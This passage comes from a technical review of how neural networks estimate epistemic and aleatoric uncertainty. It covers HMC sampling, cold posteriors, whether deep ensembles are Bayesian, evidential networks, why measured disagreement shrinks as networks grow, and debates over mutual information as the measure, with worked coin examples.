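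| Simple stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One trained network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble's average predictions were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) than variational inference's were, although only variational inference is designed to approximate the posterior. Both methods gave more confident predictions than HMC. But the table compares only average predictions, and two methods with the same average prediction can split its entropy differently between the aleatoric and epistemic terms.

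The chains did not fully explore the weights, and for some weights each chain stayed in a different region. Their predictions agreed much better: by a standard diagnostic, the chains differed little on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% for a set of film reviews. Networks within a single chain could still disagree strongly. For some images, some networks gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others near 0, so each network was confident but their average was not.

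A more accurate posterior did not always lead to better predictions. On artificially corrupted photographs, HMC was correct 70.9% of the time, about the same as a single network (71.0%) and well below the ensemble (77.0%).

### The cold posterior effect

Researchers have also disagreed about whether the ordinary posterior is worth sampling. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks predicted better after sharpening the posterior, which means raising the product of the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T with T below 1. They called this the cold posterior effect. In their experiments, the Bayesian average over the ordinary posterior (T = 1) did worse than a single trained network.

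Sharpening the posterior directly affects the epistemic term. For the two coins, T = 0.5 squares the odds, which raises the probability of "bent" from 0.621 to 0.729 and lowers the epistemic term from 0.049 to 0.042 nats without any further tosses. An epistemic estimate from a cold posterior therefore depends partly on a setting that the developer chose to improve predictions.

Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood on film reviews. When they reran the earlier image experiments without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, the effect disappeared. The usual likelihood does not count these copies as extra data, even though the network learns from them, so a sharper posterior may partly correct for this.

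Augmentation may not fully explain the effect. Wimmer also lists poor priors and misspecified likelihoods, and describes 2024 work that connects the effect to Bayesian neural networks underfitting even their training data. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and see no evidence that the posterior itself is the wrong target. Sharpening remains in use; the 2026 comparison on tabular data, for example, gave each method its own temperature.

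### Starting the chain from a trained network

Recent samplers need far less computation because they start from trained networks instead of random weights. Developers train several networks and then run a chain from each, which samples weights near those of every ensemble member. Sommer and Rügamer report that sampling then takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. In a small regression task, they needed an ensemble of 35 networks to match one chain of 1,000 samples.

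Sommer and Rügamer also collected results on larger networks. For an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, sampling improved the average log probability of the correct label from −0.30 for an ensemble to −0.26. For a classifier with 22 million weights, the average rose from −0.99 to −0.77, with no change in accuracy. In a language-model experiment that sampled 218 million of 8 billion weights, detection of out-of-distribution text improved from 0.80 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, but the loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. They selected these examples to argue for sampling, and the last two experiments in their table do not compare it with an ensemble.

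Most of the computation now goes into making predictions, because every stored sample has to process each new input. By one estimate, this can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as running one network. According to the same source, nobody can guarantee convergence.

A sampling chain that starts from a trained network may never leave that network's neighbourhood. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026), which used small networks and artificial data, the chains usually stayed within one ordering of the neurons. This doesn't affect the estimate of epistemic uncertainty if the other orderings only duplicate the same functions, but the estimate omits any different kind of solution that the chains don't reach.

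### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

The inventors of deep ensembles presented them as a non-Bayesian method. Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average well because their members cover several solutions, and the HMC comparison gave this view some support. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) set out assumptions under which ensembles count as an approximate Bayesian method.

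*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that an ensemble computes an exact Bayesian average, using empirical Bayes, in which the data determine the prior. Suppose M networks all reach the highest likelihood the architecture allows, and the prior gives each a probability of 1/M and every other network zero. Because the M likelihoods are equal, they cancel in Bayes' rule and the posterior equals the prior. Averaging over this posterior gives exactly the ensemble's prediction. This prior also maximises p(D), the average likelihood under the prior, because an average cannot exceed the maximum.

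The theorem does not require the networks to differ. It also holds for a single best-fitting network with a prior probability of 1, where the epistemic term is zero. The proof identifies a prior under which the ensemble is Bayesian, but that prior assumes that one of the trained networks is right. The proof does not show that the networks' disagreement matches the epistemic term under a prior that someone chose before seeing the data.

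*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) treats both approaches as optimisation over probability distributions and proposes ensembles whose members interact during training. Citing this work, Sommer and Rügamer say that ordinary ensembles are not a valid approximation to the posterior, except in special cases.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) considers random network distillation in infinitely wide networks. In this method, one network is trained to match the outputs of another whose random weights stay fixed, and its errors indicate unfamiliar inputs. A modified version reproduces the exact Bayesian spread at infinite width, but real networks have finite width.

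The dispute is therefore partly about what the word "Bayesian" means. For someone using an epistemic estimate, it matters more whether the ensemble's spread matches the spread of the posterior they have in mind. Training alone can also make the ensemble's members disagree.

### Ensembles and the bootstrap

Jain and Bates used the *bootstrap*, which does not rely on a Bayesian interpretation of ensembles. It repeatedly gives the training examples new random weights and trains a model on each version. The disagreement between these models indicates how much the result depends on the particular examples collected. In a logistic regression with two parameters, they compared 100 bootstrap models with 100 samples drawn from the true posterior by Markov chain. The two sets gave closely matching curves of mutual information.

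They also proved that the ratio of the two mutual informations approaches 1 as the training set grows. Like their large-sample formula, the proof assumes that the model is correct and its parameters are identifiable. They acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

For deep networks, they trained one ensemble on the full data and one on each bootstrap version, so they could split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the reweighted data and a part due to random training seeds. On CIFAR-10, they used ten networks per ensemble and ten bootstrap versions, which required 110 networks in total. The first two columns of numbers give the average size of each quantity relative to the seed part.

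| Task | Data part | Ordinary ensemble | Rank correlation of ensemble with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions, 900 photographs | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News, 120,000 articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On CIFAR-10, the whole bootstrap estimate was therefore about 1.21 times the seed part, and the ensemble captured roughly 78% (0.94/1.21) of the whole estimate. The same rough calculation gives 61% for ImageNet, 54% for skin lesions and 62% for news articles. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work well because they capture most of a sound estimate.

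That conclusion depends on accepting the bootstrap as the reference for deep networks, because only the logistic regression was compared with exact posterior samples. Bayes' rule with a fixed model and prior involves no random seeds, so the larger part of the deep-network estimate, which comes from the seeds, has no direct counterpart in the exact posterior. Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty in the prediction more effectively than additional data, which is hard to reconcile with treating the estimate as a measure of what could be learned from more data.

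### Evidential networks

*Evidential deep learning* replaces the set of networks with one network that outputs a distribution over possible predictions. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number α_k for each class. The average probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the numbers, and a larger sum makes the distribution narrower. The values (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give an average of one half, but their standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.025, respectively. The network is supposed to output a large sum when it has plenty of evidence and a small one when it has little. The method needs only a single pass, so it is attractive when speed matters.

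Training data contain labels but no correct values for the amount of evidence. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that minimising a loss on those labels does not reward faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. For example, suppose a single input has repeated labels, half A and half B. If the loss uses only the average prediction, the evidence values (2, 2) and (200, 200) both give a loss of 0.693, so training has no reason to favour either.

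Another common loss is the average log loss of predictions drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. It is 0.833 for (2, 2) and 0.694 for (200, 200). Any prediction that differs from the true label distribution has a higher average log loss, so the loss is lowest when the Dirichlet distribution has no spread, however many labels the network has seen.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which has every α_k equal to 1. If the penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the network's distribution to the flat one, and the label loss is an average over examples, the optimum for this input is α_k = 1 + f_k/λ, where f_k is the frequency of label k. The total evidence added to the flat distribution is then 1/λ, so λ = 0.01 gives the equivalent of 100 labels, however many the network was trained on for this input. Under Bayes' rule with a flat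 prior, the added evidence would equal the actual number of labels. Setting λ to one divided by that number would reproduce Bayes' rule here, but the number differs between inputs, and most inputs in a real dataset occur only once.

In 2024, Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential methods with the spread of models trained on resampled data, which does depend on the size of the training set. They concluded that the epistemic values are meaningful only relative to one another. Such values can still be useful for ranking inputs.

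Some designs obtain evidence from sources other than the label loss. Prior networks train on examples of out-of-distribution inputs, and posterior networks estimate the density of training data around an input. Gillis and Trappenberg note that these additions address the overconfidence of basic evidential networks far from the training data. Prior networks still depend on how well the chosen examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs they later receive.

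## Why measured disagreement shrinks as networks grow

In practice, the epistemic estimate usually falls as networks grow. In theory it should rise, because a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways, so its posterior should cover a wider range of functions. The fall is called *epistemic collapse* when there is no matching gain in knowledge. Some proposed explanations concern averaging inside a large network, and others concern the arithmetic of comparing only a few networks.

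### The first reports

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied network size and training set size together. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They also ran the experiment with dropout, using 30 passes per image. On MNIST, more training images lowered the epistemic estimate, as expected, but so did more neurons. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was low for the largest networks with the fewest training images, where it should have been highest. This region is the "hole" of the title. Accuracy did not drop for the large networks, so overfitting does not seem to explain the result.

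A related problem appeared in an ensemble of ten ResNet18 image-recognition networks when it was trained on fewer than 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adding images raised the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the estimate barely distinguished the test images the ensemble got right from those it got wrong. Once the training set had 1,000 images, adding more lowered the estimate.

The hole also affects out-of-distribution detection. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. For large networks with little training data, the average estimate was lower on the house numbers than on CIFAR-10 test images, and ranking images by the estimate did worse than chance. They could not explain why the same happened for small networks with plenty of data. They also tested the MNIST networks on clothing images. The estimate was higher on these than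 on digits at every network size, but the gap narrowed as the networks grew.

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, counted how often the estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose with network size, as it is expected to. They enlarged the two hidden layers in steps, from 128 and 64 neurons to 2,048 and 1,024. When they compared neighbouring sizes of deep ensemble, the larger networks had the higher estimate in none of the comparisons on MNIST, 17% on SVHN and 15% on CIFAR-10. Dropout and evidential networks did no better.

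These results count as a failure only if the epistemic term ought to rise with size. Fellaji and colleagues show that it does in Bayesian linear regression with uncorrelated features and independent priors on the weights, where the average epistemic variance is

k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

for k features, n examples, a prior variance of σ₀² and a noise variance of σ². If both variances are 1 and there are 99 examples, 10 features give a variance of 0.1 and 50 features give 0.5. Nobody has a formula like this for deep networks. Adding neurons also changes which functions the prior favours, so the exact epistemic term of a larger network could be lower.

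They prove that, under the exact posterior, a new example never raises the epistemic term on average. They infer that where the estimate rose with more data, the approximation to the posterior must have been poor. But their proof averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Real labels that contradict those predictions can raise even the exact term, so a misspecified model is another possible cause of the rise.

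Fellaji and colleagues also propose a remedy, the *conflictual* ensemble. Each network's loss slightly favors a different class, which is equivalent to adding one invented label for every 20 real ones. With this change, the larger networks had the higher estimate in at least 96% of comparisons. Detection of unfamiliar images improved from 69.1% to 74.2% on CIFAR-10 (chance is 50%) but fell from 88.3% to 86.2% on MNIST.

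The added preference also keeps the estimate permanently above zero. Suppose there are ten classes and one input is always labelled A. The loss is lowest when the network that favours A gives it a probability of 1, and each of the other nine gives A a probability of 1/1.05 = 0.952 and the remainder to its own favoured class. The epistemic estimate is then 0.099 nats, however many labels the networks are trained on. A conflictual ensemble can therefore show the expected trend, but the size of its estimate depends on a setting in the loss.

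### Ensembles of ensembles

Averaging can hide disagreement without removing it. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, demonstrates this by dividing a large ensemble into groups and treating each group's average prediction as if it came from a single network. The chain rule for mutual information splits the disagreement among all the networks into two parts:

I(label; network) = I(label; group) + I(label; network | group)

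The first part on the right is the disagreement between the group averages. The second is the disagreement inside each group, averaged over the groups.

For example, if four networks give label A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the epistemic estimate is 0.1608 nats. Pairing the first network with the third and the second with the fourth gives average probabilities of 0.65 and 0.45. The estimate from these two averages is only 0.0203 nats, even though the networks haven't changed, because averaging hides the 0.1405 nats of disagreement within the pairs.

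As the groups grow, each group's average prediction approaches the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. The average of M independent predictions has 1/M the variance of a single prediction, so when the group averages differ only slightly, the disagreement between them falls roughly in proportion to 1/M.

Kirsch first tested this on a toy problem, fitting a sine curve to four data points. He kept the number of groups at ten and increased the size of each from 1 network to 64. Disagreement between groups fell steadily, even in the gaps between data points, where information was scarcest. Groups of decision trees behaved the same way, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

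Kirsch then regrouped 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, from 24 groups of one to 2 groups of 12. As the groups grew, the epistemic uncertainty estimates for SVHN images of house numbers moved towards zero, and detection of these images slowly worsened. He describes the loss as modest, but large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines.

This experiment changed the number of groups as well as their size, and comparing fewer predictions also lowers the estimate. For small differences, the expected estimate is proportional to (1/M) × (S − 1)/S for S groups of M networks. Going from 24 groups of one to 2 groups of 12 would therefore reduce it by a factor of 23. Averaging accounts for a factor of 12, and having fewer groups accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9. The toy problem kept the number of groups fixed, so it avoids this second effect.

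### Implicit ensembling

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is already an ensemble. Each layer adds up signals from many units, which may work like averaging the predictions of many smaller networks. He calls this *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles, and most of the disagreement would be inside its members, where comparing the members' predictions would miss it.

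To look for the effect, he trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and he multiplied both widths by up to 128. The table gives the average estimates of epistemic uncertainty for digits and for clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. "Detection" is the probability that a random clothing image has a higher estimate than a random digit.

| Width | Estimate, digits | Estimate, clothing | Detection |
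|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Accuracy on the digits stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%. The estimate for clothing images halved, although the wide networks had no more information about clothing than the narrow ones. Detection of unfamiliar images still improved slightly, because the estimate for digits fell by a factor of four. Detection depends only on how the images are ranked, so it can improve while every estimate shrinks. However, a fixed threshold chosen for the narrow networks would flag fewer of the unfamiliar images if it were kept for the wide ones.

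Kirsch had already questioned this use of the estimate in an informal 2021 note signed "Andreas". If every member of an ensemble became good at recognising when an image is unfamiliar and gave all classes equal probability for such images, the members would agree and their estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be zero.

If wide networks contain ensembles, it should be possible to separate their members. Kirsch trained ten masks on one MNIST network of width ×64, leaving its weights fixed. Each mask keeps some rows and columns of the weights in every layer and removes the rest. Training made the masks as different as possible while keeping the loss on the training images low. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same full width.

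This shows that one wide network contains different sub-networks that all perform the task, but not that it works by averaging them. The search rewarded differences between the masks, so it may have created some of the disagreement. The comparison is also with wide networks, whose estimate on digits had already fallen to about a quarter of the narrowest networks' value. When Kirsch used total uncertainty to detect clothing images, the extracted ensemble did worse than the single network it came from.

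He also extracted ensembles from large image classifiers that other developers had trained. Many of these classifiers compute features for each region of an image and average them before the final prediction. He removed the averaging step to get a separate prediction for each region, then used the disagreement between regions as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. With the largest ResNet ensembles, rejecting the most uncertain images by this estimate improved accuracy and log loss more than rejecting them by the original network's entropy, but calibration was worse. However, one region of a photograph may show a dog and another only grass, so their predictions can differ even if the network has nothing left to learn about dogs.

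Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they do not prove that implicit ensembling causes collapse in wide networks.

### Do infinitely wide networks agree?

Kirsch also connects his hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks, but his description does not match the theory he cites. He writes that in this limit, networks with the same architecture reach the same function whatever their random starting weights, so an ensemble of them would have no disagreement.

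*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derives the distribution of predictions across random starting weights for infinitely wide networks trained on squared error. In this limit, all the networks have the same *neural tangent kernel*, Θ, which measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. But the function each network computes before training, f₀, is random, and training removes only part of that randomness.

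The formula is simple for one training example with input x₁ and answer y₁. After training, the network predicts

f(x) = f₀(x) + w × (y₁ − f₀(x₁))

where w = Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁). At the training input, w is 1 and every network predicts y₁. Where w is near 0, each network keeps roughly the output it started with. If the starting outputs have a variance of 1 at both inputs and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the trained networks' predictions at x is

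1 − 2wρ + w² = (1 − ρ²) + (w − ρ)²

With w = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the ensemble's variance is 0.68. Exact Bayesian inference for the same infinitely wide network gives a variance of 1 − ρ² = 0.64. The ensemble's members therefore disagree slightly more than samples from the exact posterior would, and the formula shows that with one training example they can never disagree less. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) proved the same inequality for any number of noise-free training examples in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

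Lee and colleagues checked their formula against 100 trained networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units each. The mean and variance of the networks' outputs followed the predicted values throughout training. After training, the networks still disagreed on inputs between the training points.

The remaining spread comes from the random starting outputs, so it would disappear if every network started with an output of zero everywhere. The theory also assumes that individual weights hardly move during training, which may not be true of ordinary classifiers. Still, infinite width alone does not make all networks compute the same function, so this part of the theory does not support Kirsch's explanation.

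### Collapse in graph networks

Separately trained networks can agree too much even when they are not unusually large. A graph neural network makes predictions about linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the sensors on a road network, and each of its layers combines information from neighbouring items. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five standard graph networks on eight datasets and found that separately trained networks made very similar predictions.

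In classification, the ensembles gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with about 20% in well-known experiments on images. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results. On a dataset of traffic speeds, the ensemble's average log loss was 2.39, worse than the 1.37 from predicting the same bell curve for every location.

Vieira and colleagues derived an upper limit on the networks' disagreement that depends on how strongly the networks smooth values across neighbouring items. This limit suggests that disagreement should shrink less in graphs where neighbours tend to differ, and their experiments are consistent with this. Smoothing is also a form of averaging, but it comes from the network's design, not its width.

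### Limits set by a small number of networks

Part of the problem arises even if every network is a perfect draw from the posterior. As shown earlier, an epistemic estimate from N networks cannot exceed log N. It also cannot exceed log C, where C is the number of classes, because the total uncertainty cannot. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) combines the two limits as log min(C, N). With ten networks and two classes, the estimate can be at most log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

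With few networks, the estimate also tends to be too low, because the mean of a few predictions lies closer to those predictions than the mean of the whole posterior does. Suppose the posterior is split evenly between the earlier predictions of 0.99 and 0.01, which gives an epistemic term of 0.637 nats. Two networks drawn at random come from the same half 50% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. The expected estimate is 0.319 nats with two networks and 0.528 with five.

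Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with the *jackknife*, which recomputes the estimate with each network left out in turn:

corrected estimate = N × (estimate from all N) − (N − 1) × (average estimate with one left out)

In the earlier example, three networks gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the estimate was 0.137 nats. Leaving out each network in turn gives estimates of 0.046, 0.205 and 0.063, which lead to a corrected estimate of 0.200 nats. The correction needs no further predictions, but it is approximate and assumes that the networks are independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution differs from the right posterior, the correction does not remove the resulting error.

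A small ensemble also cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic values. If all five members of an ensemble are completely certain, the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic estimate depends only on the number of votes for each class. A 5–0 vote gives an estimate of zero, and a 4–1 vote gives the next smallest possible value, 0.500 nats.

If 1% of the posterior's networks assign probability 1 to B and the rest assign probability 1 to A, the exact epistemic term is 0.056 nats. 95% of the time, an ensemble of five drawn from this posterior will include no network that predicts B, so its estimate will be zero. The other 5% of the time, its estimate will be at least 0.500 nats, about nine times the correct value.

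The gap narrows as the networks become less certain. Along its edge, all the networks but one are certain, and the last divides its probability between two classes. Its entropy is at most log 2, so the aleatoric term, which averages over all N networks, is at most log(2)/N. This bound is 0.139 nats for five networks and 0.014 for fifty. Some pairs of values below it are unattainable. Christensen and colleagues proved this description of the edge for two classes. For more than two, it is a conjecture that their simulations support.

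The upper limit on the epistemic share matters most for confident predictions. Suppose four of five networks are certain of A and the fifth gives B a probability of 1%. The total uncertainty is 0.0144 nats, of which 0.0032, or 22%, is epistemic. With two classes, no other set of five predictions with the same total has a larger epistemic share. If the fifth network instead gives B a probability of 10%, the largest possible share rises to 34%. The largest possible share approaches zero as the total does. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so a small ensemble of them can produce only a low epistemic share for more of its predictions.

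To test this, Christensen and colleagues trained four sizes of EfficientNet, from B0 with 4 million weights to B6 with 41 million, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They left three classes out of training to use as unfamiliar images. As the networks grew, both the aleatoric and epistemic terms fell, and the epistemic share of the total dropped to about 20% for the largest. Accuracy improved, as did detection of the unfamiliar classes. The aleatoric term often detected these classes better than the epistemic term did, although unfamiliar inputs are supposed to raise the epistemic term.

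Adding B0 networks to an ensemble raised the epistemic share, as the theory predicts. But Christensen and colleagues do not consider the edge the only cause of collapse. The edge limits the epistemic share of a given total but does not explain why the total falls. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of size, because training lasted between 200 and 1,200 epochs, depending on the dataset and the size of the network, and Young proves that under some conditions long training alone drives an ensemble's disagreement to zero.

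### Shrinking disagreement and shrinking error

A smaller estimate of epistemic uncertainty is appropriate if larger networks really know more. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared these two changes directly. They started with the average log loss of an ensemble's members and subtracted an estimate of the noise that no model could remove. Averaging the members' predictions removes part of the remaining loss. That part measures their disagreement, and the rest is error they share.

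Disagreement and shared error both fell as the models grew, but disagreement fell more slowly. For one family of models trained on web text, disagreement was proportional to the number of weights to the power −0.162, and shared error to the power −0.240. A model with ten times as many weights would therefore have 31% less disagreement and 42% less shared error. Mutual information fell similarly slowly.

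In these models, disagreement fell proportionally less than the avoidable error, so it became a larger share of that error. This is compatible with the EfficientNet result, where the epistemic share was a fraction of the total predictive entropy, including noise. But the size of the shared error depends on how much of the loss is noise. Nobody knows that exactly for natural text, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a range of plausible values.

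## Whether mutual information measures lack of knowledge

A small ensemble or a poor approximation can make the estimate of epistemic uncertainty too low. An exact posterior would remove those errors, but researchers disagree about whether mutual information is the right way to summarize the posterior, even in a case as simple as a single coin.

### An unknown coin and a trick coin

One observer has a coin of unknown bias and treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Another knows that their coin has the same face on both sides, and thinks it is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed. The table gives the exact terms in nats.

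| Belief | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown coin | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Trick coin | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Both observers give heads a probability of one half, so their total uncertainty is the same, 0.693 nats. Under each hypothesis about the trick coin, the outcome is certain, so all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. Under many hypotheses about the unknown coin, the toss is fairly even, and the average entropy over all of them is 0.5 nats, which leaves only 0.193 nats for the epistemic term.

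Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that this ranking is backwards, because the holder of the trick coin has ruled out every bias except two, whereas a uniform belief usually represents complete ignorance. They conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) defend the ranking in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, although they want to replace mutual information for other reasons. They argue that the number of remaining hypotheses doesn't matter for a prediction, only how much their predictions differ. Before the first toss, the holder of the trick coin has no idea which of two opposite predictions is right.

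*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) uses the same pair of beliefs to sort the literature. It places Wimmer and colleagues in a school that equates epistemic uncertainty with the number of plausible hypotheses, and Houlsby, Gal and Kirsch in one that equates it with disagreement among those hypotheses. A third school measures it by distance from the training data, and cannot rank the two coins without knowing what data each observer has seen.

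Part of the dispute arises because the epistemic term covers only one label. The first toss of the trick coin gives 0.693 nats of information about the coin, and later tosses give none. For the unknown coin, the first toss gives 0.193 nats and the second 0.137. After seven tosses the total is 0.716 nats, more than the trick coin can ever provide, and it grows without limit. There is therefore more to learn about the unknown coin than about the trick coin, even though learning it would improve the next prediction less.

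### The properties that Wimmer and colleagues require

Wimmer and colleagues list six properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. The table restates each property in words and shows whether the entropy-based measures satisfy it.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| No measure is negative | Holds |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero when one hypothesis is certain | Holds |
| Total and epistemic uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief | Holds for the total, fails for the epistemic term |
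| Spreading a belief out around the same average raises total and epistemic uncertainty | The total stays the same, the epistemic term rises |
| Moving a belief towards even odds raises total and aleatoric uncertainty | Wimmer and colleagues report no failure |
| Moving a belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | Fails |

Total uncertainty depends only on the average prediction, so it does not rise when a belief spreads out without changing that average. This is why the unknown coin and the trick coin have the same total.

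Mutual information, the epistemic term, always satisfies the property about spreading. Entropy is a concave function, so moving hypotheses further apart around a fixed average lowers their average entropy and leaves the total unchanged, which raises the epistemic term. Wimmer and colleagues also say that the term fails this property, but their example does not keep the average fixed. It compares a belief split between 0.45 and 0.95, which has an average of 0.70, with the uniform belief, which has an average of 0.50. The epistemic term rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats.

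Two of the properties also conflict. Replacing each possible bias θ of the unknown coin with a double-headed coin with probability θ, and a double-tailed coin otherwise, gives exactly the belief about the trick coin. The chance of heads is still θ on average, so this only spreads the belief out. If spreading must raise epistemic uncertainty, the trick coin has more of it than the unknown coin, and the uniform belief cannot have the most. Wimmer and colleagues also give a weaker version, in which spreading must not lower epistemic uncertainty, and under it the two coins must have equal amounts. Kirchhof and colleagues say that the properties make the trick coin's epistemic uncertainty close to zero, but no measure that satisfies the list can rank it below the unknown coin.

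Yusuf Sale and Eyke Hüllermeier, who worked on the original list, later helped revise it in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023). Among beliefs with no aleatoric uncertainty, the revised list requires the epistemic measure to be highest when every label is equally likely to be the certain one, which for two labels is the trick coin. It still requires total uncertainty to be highest for the uniform belief.

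The last property in the table fails because the epistemic term depends on where the hypotheses lie. If the chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the epistemic term is 0.027 nats. Moving the interval to 0.45–0.85 raises it to 0.030, and moving it to 0–0.4 raises it to 0.047. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a fault because the observer has narrowed the chance of heads to an interval of the same width each time.

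*Subjective Risk Decomposition* replies that errors of the same size in probability can add different amounts to the expected log loss. Predicting 50% when the true chance is 51% adds 0.0002 nats, but predicting 1% when the true chance is 2% adds 0.0039, about twenty times as much. Anyone who cares about log loss should therefore want the measure to rise near 0 and 1. Under squared error, both mistakes add the same amount to the expected loss, and the property holds.

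### Whether the two terms should add up

Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding the aleatoric and epistemic terms. They argue that a learner who knows nothing should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If these maximums are equal, the aleatoric term, which is the difference between them, must be zero even when the outcome is random. On this view, total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, and rises towards it as the learner gets more data.

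The argument assumes that complete ignorance should give the highest epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information for the uniform belief is only 0.193 nats, which avoids the contradiction. Someone who interprets epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible predictions therefore has no reason to give up the claim that total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

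Their concern about the aleatoric term does not depend on that assumption. The term is 0.5 nats for the unknown coin, but the entropy of the actual coin could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats. The term would also be 0.5 if the observer had picked the coin at random from a factory known to produce coins of every bias in equal numbers, so this average can't be used to distinguish knowledge of a population from having no information at all.

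In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wimmer and colleagues increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. The aleatoric estimate fell in three of four cases, although more data should not change the noise. This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because a steady fall suggests that the prior or the approximation did not suit the data. Under exact Bayesian updating, the aleatoric term stays the same on average if the labels follow the model's own predictions. For the unknown coin, it is still 0.5 nats after one toss, whether the coin lands heads or tails.

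### Comparing hypotheses with each other

Hofman and colleagues describe the entropy split as still standard practice in 2026, but list several alternatives. Schweighofer and colleagues object that mutual information compares each hypothesis with the average prediction, as if the average were the truth. If one of the hypotheses is true, the average may match none of them. They compare the hypotheses with each other instead:

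pairwise = Σ_h Σ_h′ p(h | D) × p(h′ | D) × KL(p_h ‖ p_h′)

The new total uncertainty is the sum of the usual aleatoric term and the new epistemic term. It equals the expected log loss of predicting with one hypothesis drawn from the posterior when a second, independent draw is the truth.

The pairwise measure equals the mutual information plus the average divergence in the opposite direction, from the average prediction to each hypothesis. For two networks that give 0.99 and 0.01, the mutual information is 0.637 nats and the opposite divergence is 1.614, so the pairwise measure is 2.252. Schweighofer and colleagues use three differently shaped beliefs about a coin to show that the pairwise measure can differ between beliefs with the same average and the same mutual information.

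However, the pairwise measure has no upper limit. It is infinite for the trick coin, because each hypothesis assigns zero probability to the outcome that is certain under the other. It also overstates the loss from predicting with the average of the hypotheses, since averaging avoids much of the risk of choosing the wrong one. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* shows that the pairwise measure is about twice the mutual information when the hypotheses differ only slightly, so in that case the two usually rank inputs the same way.

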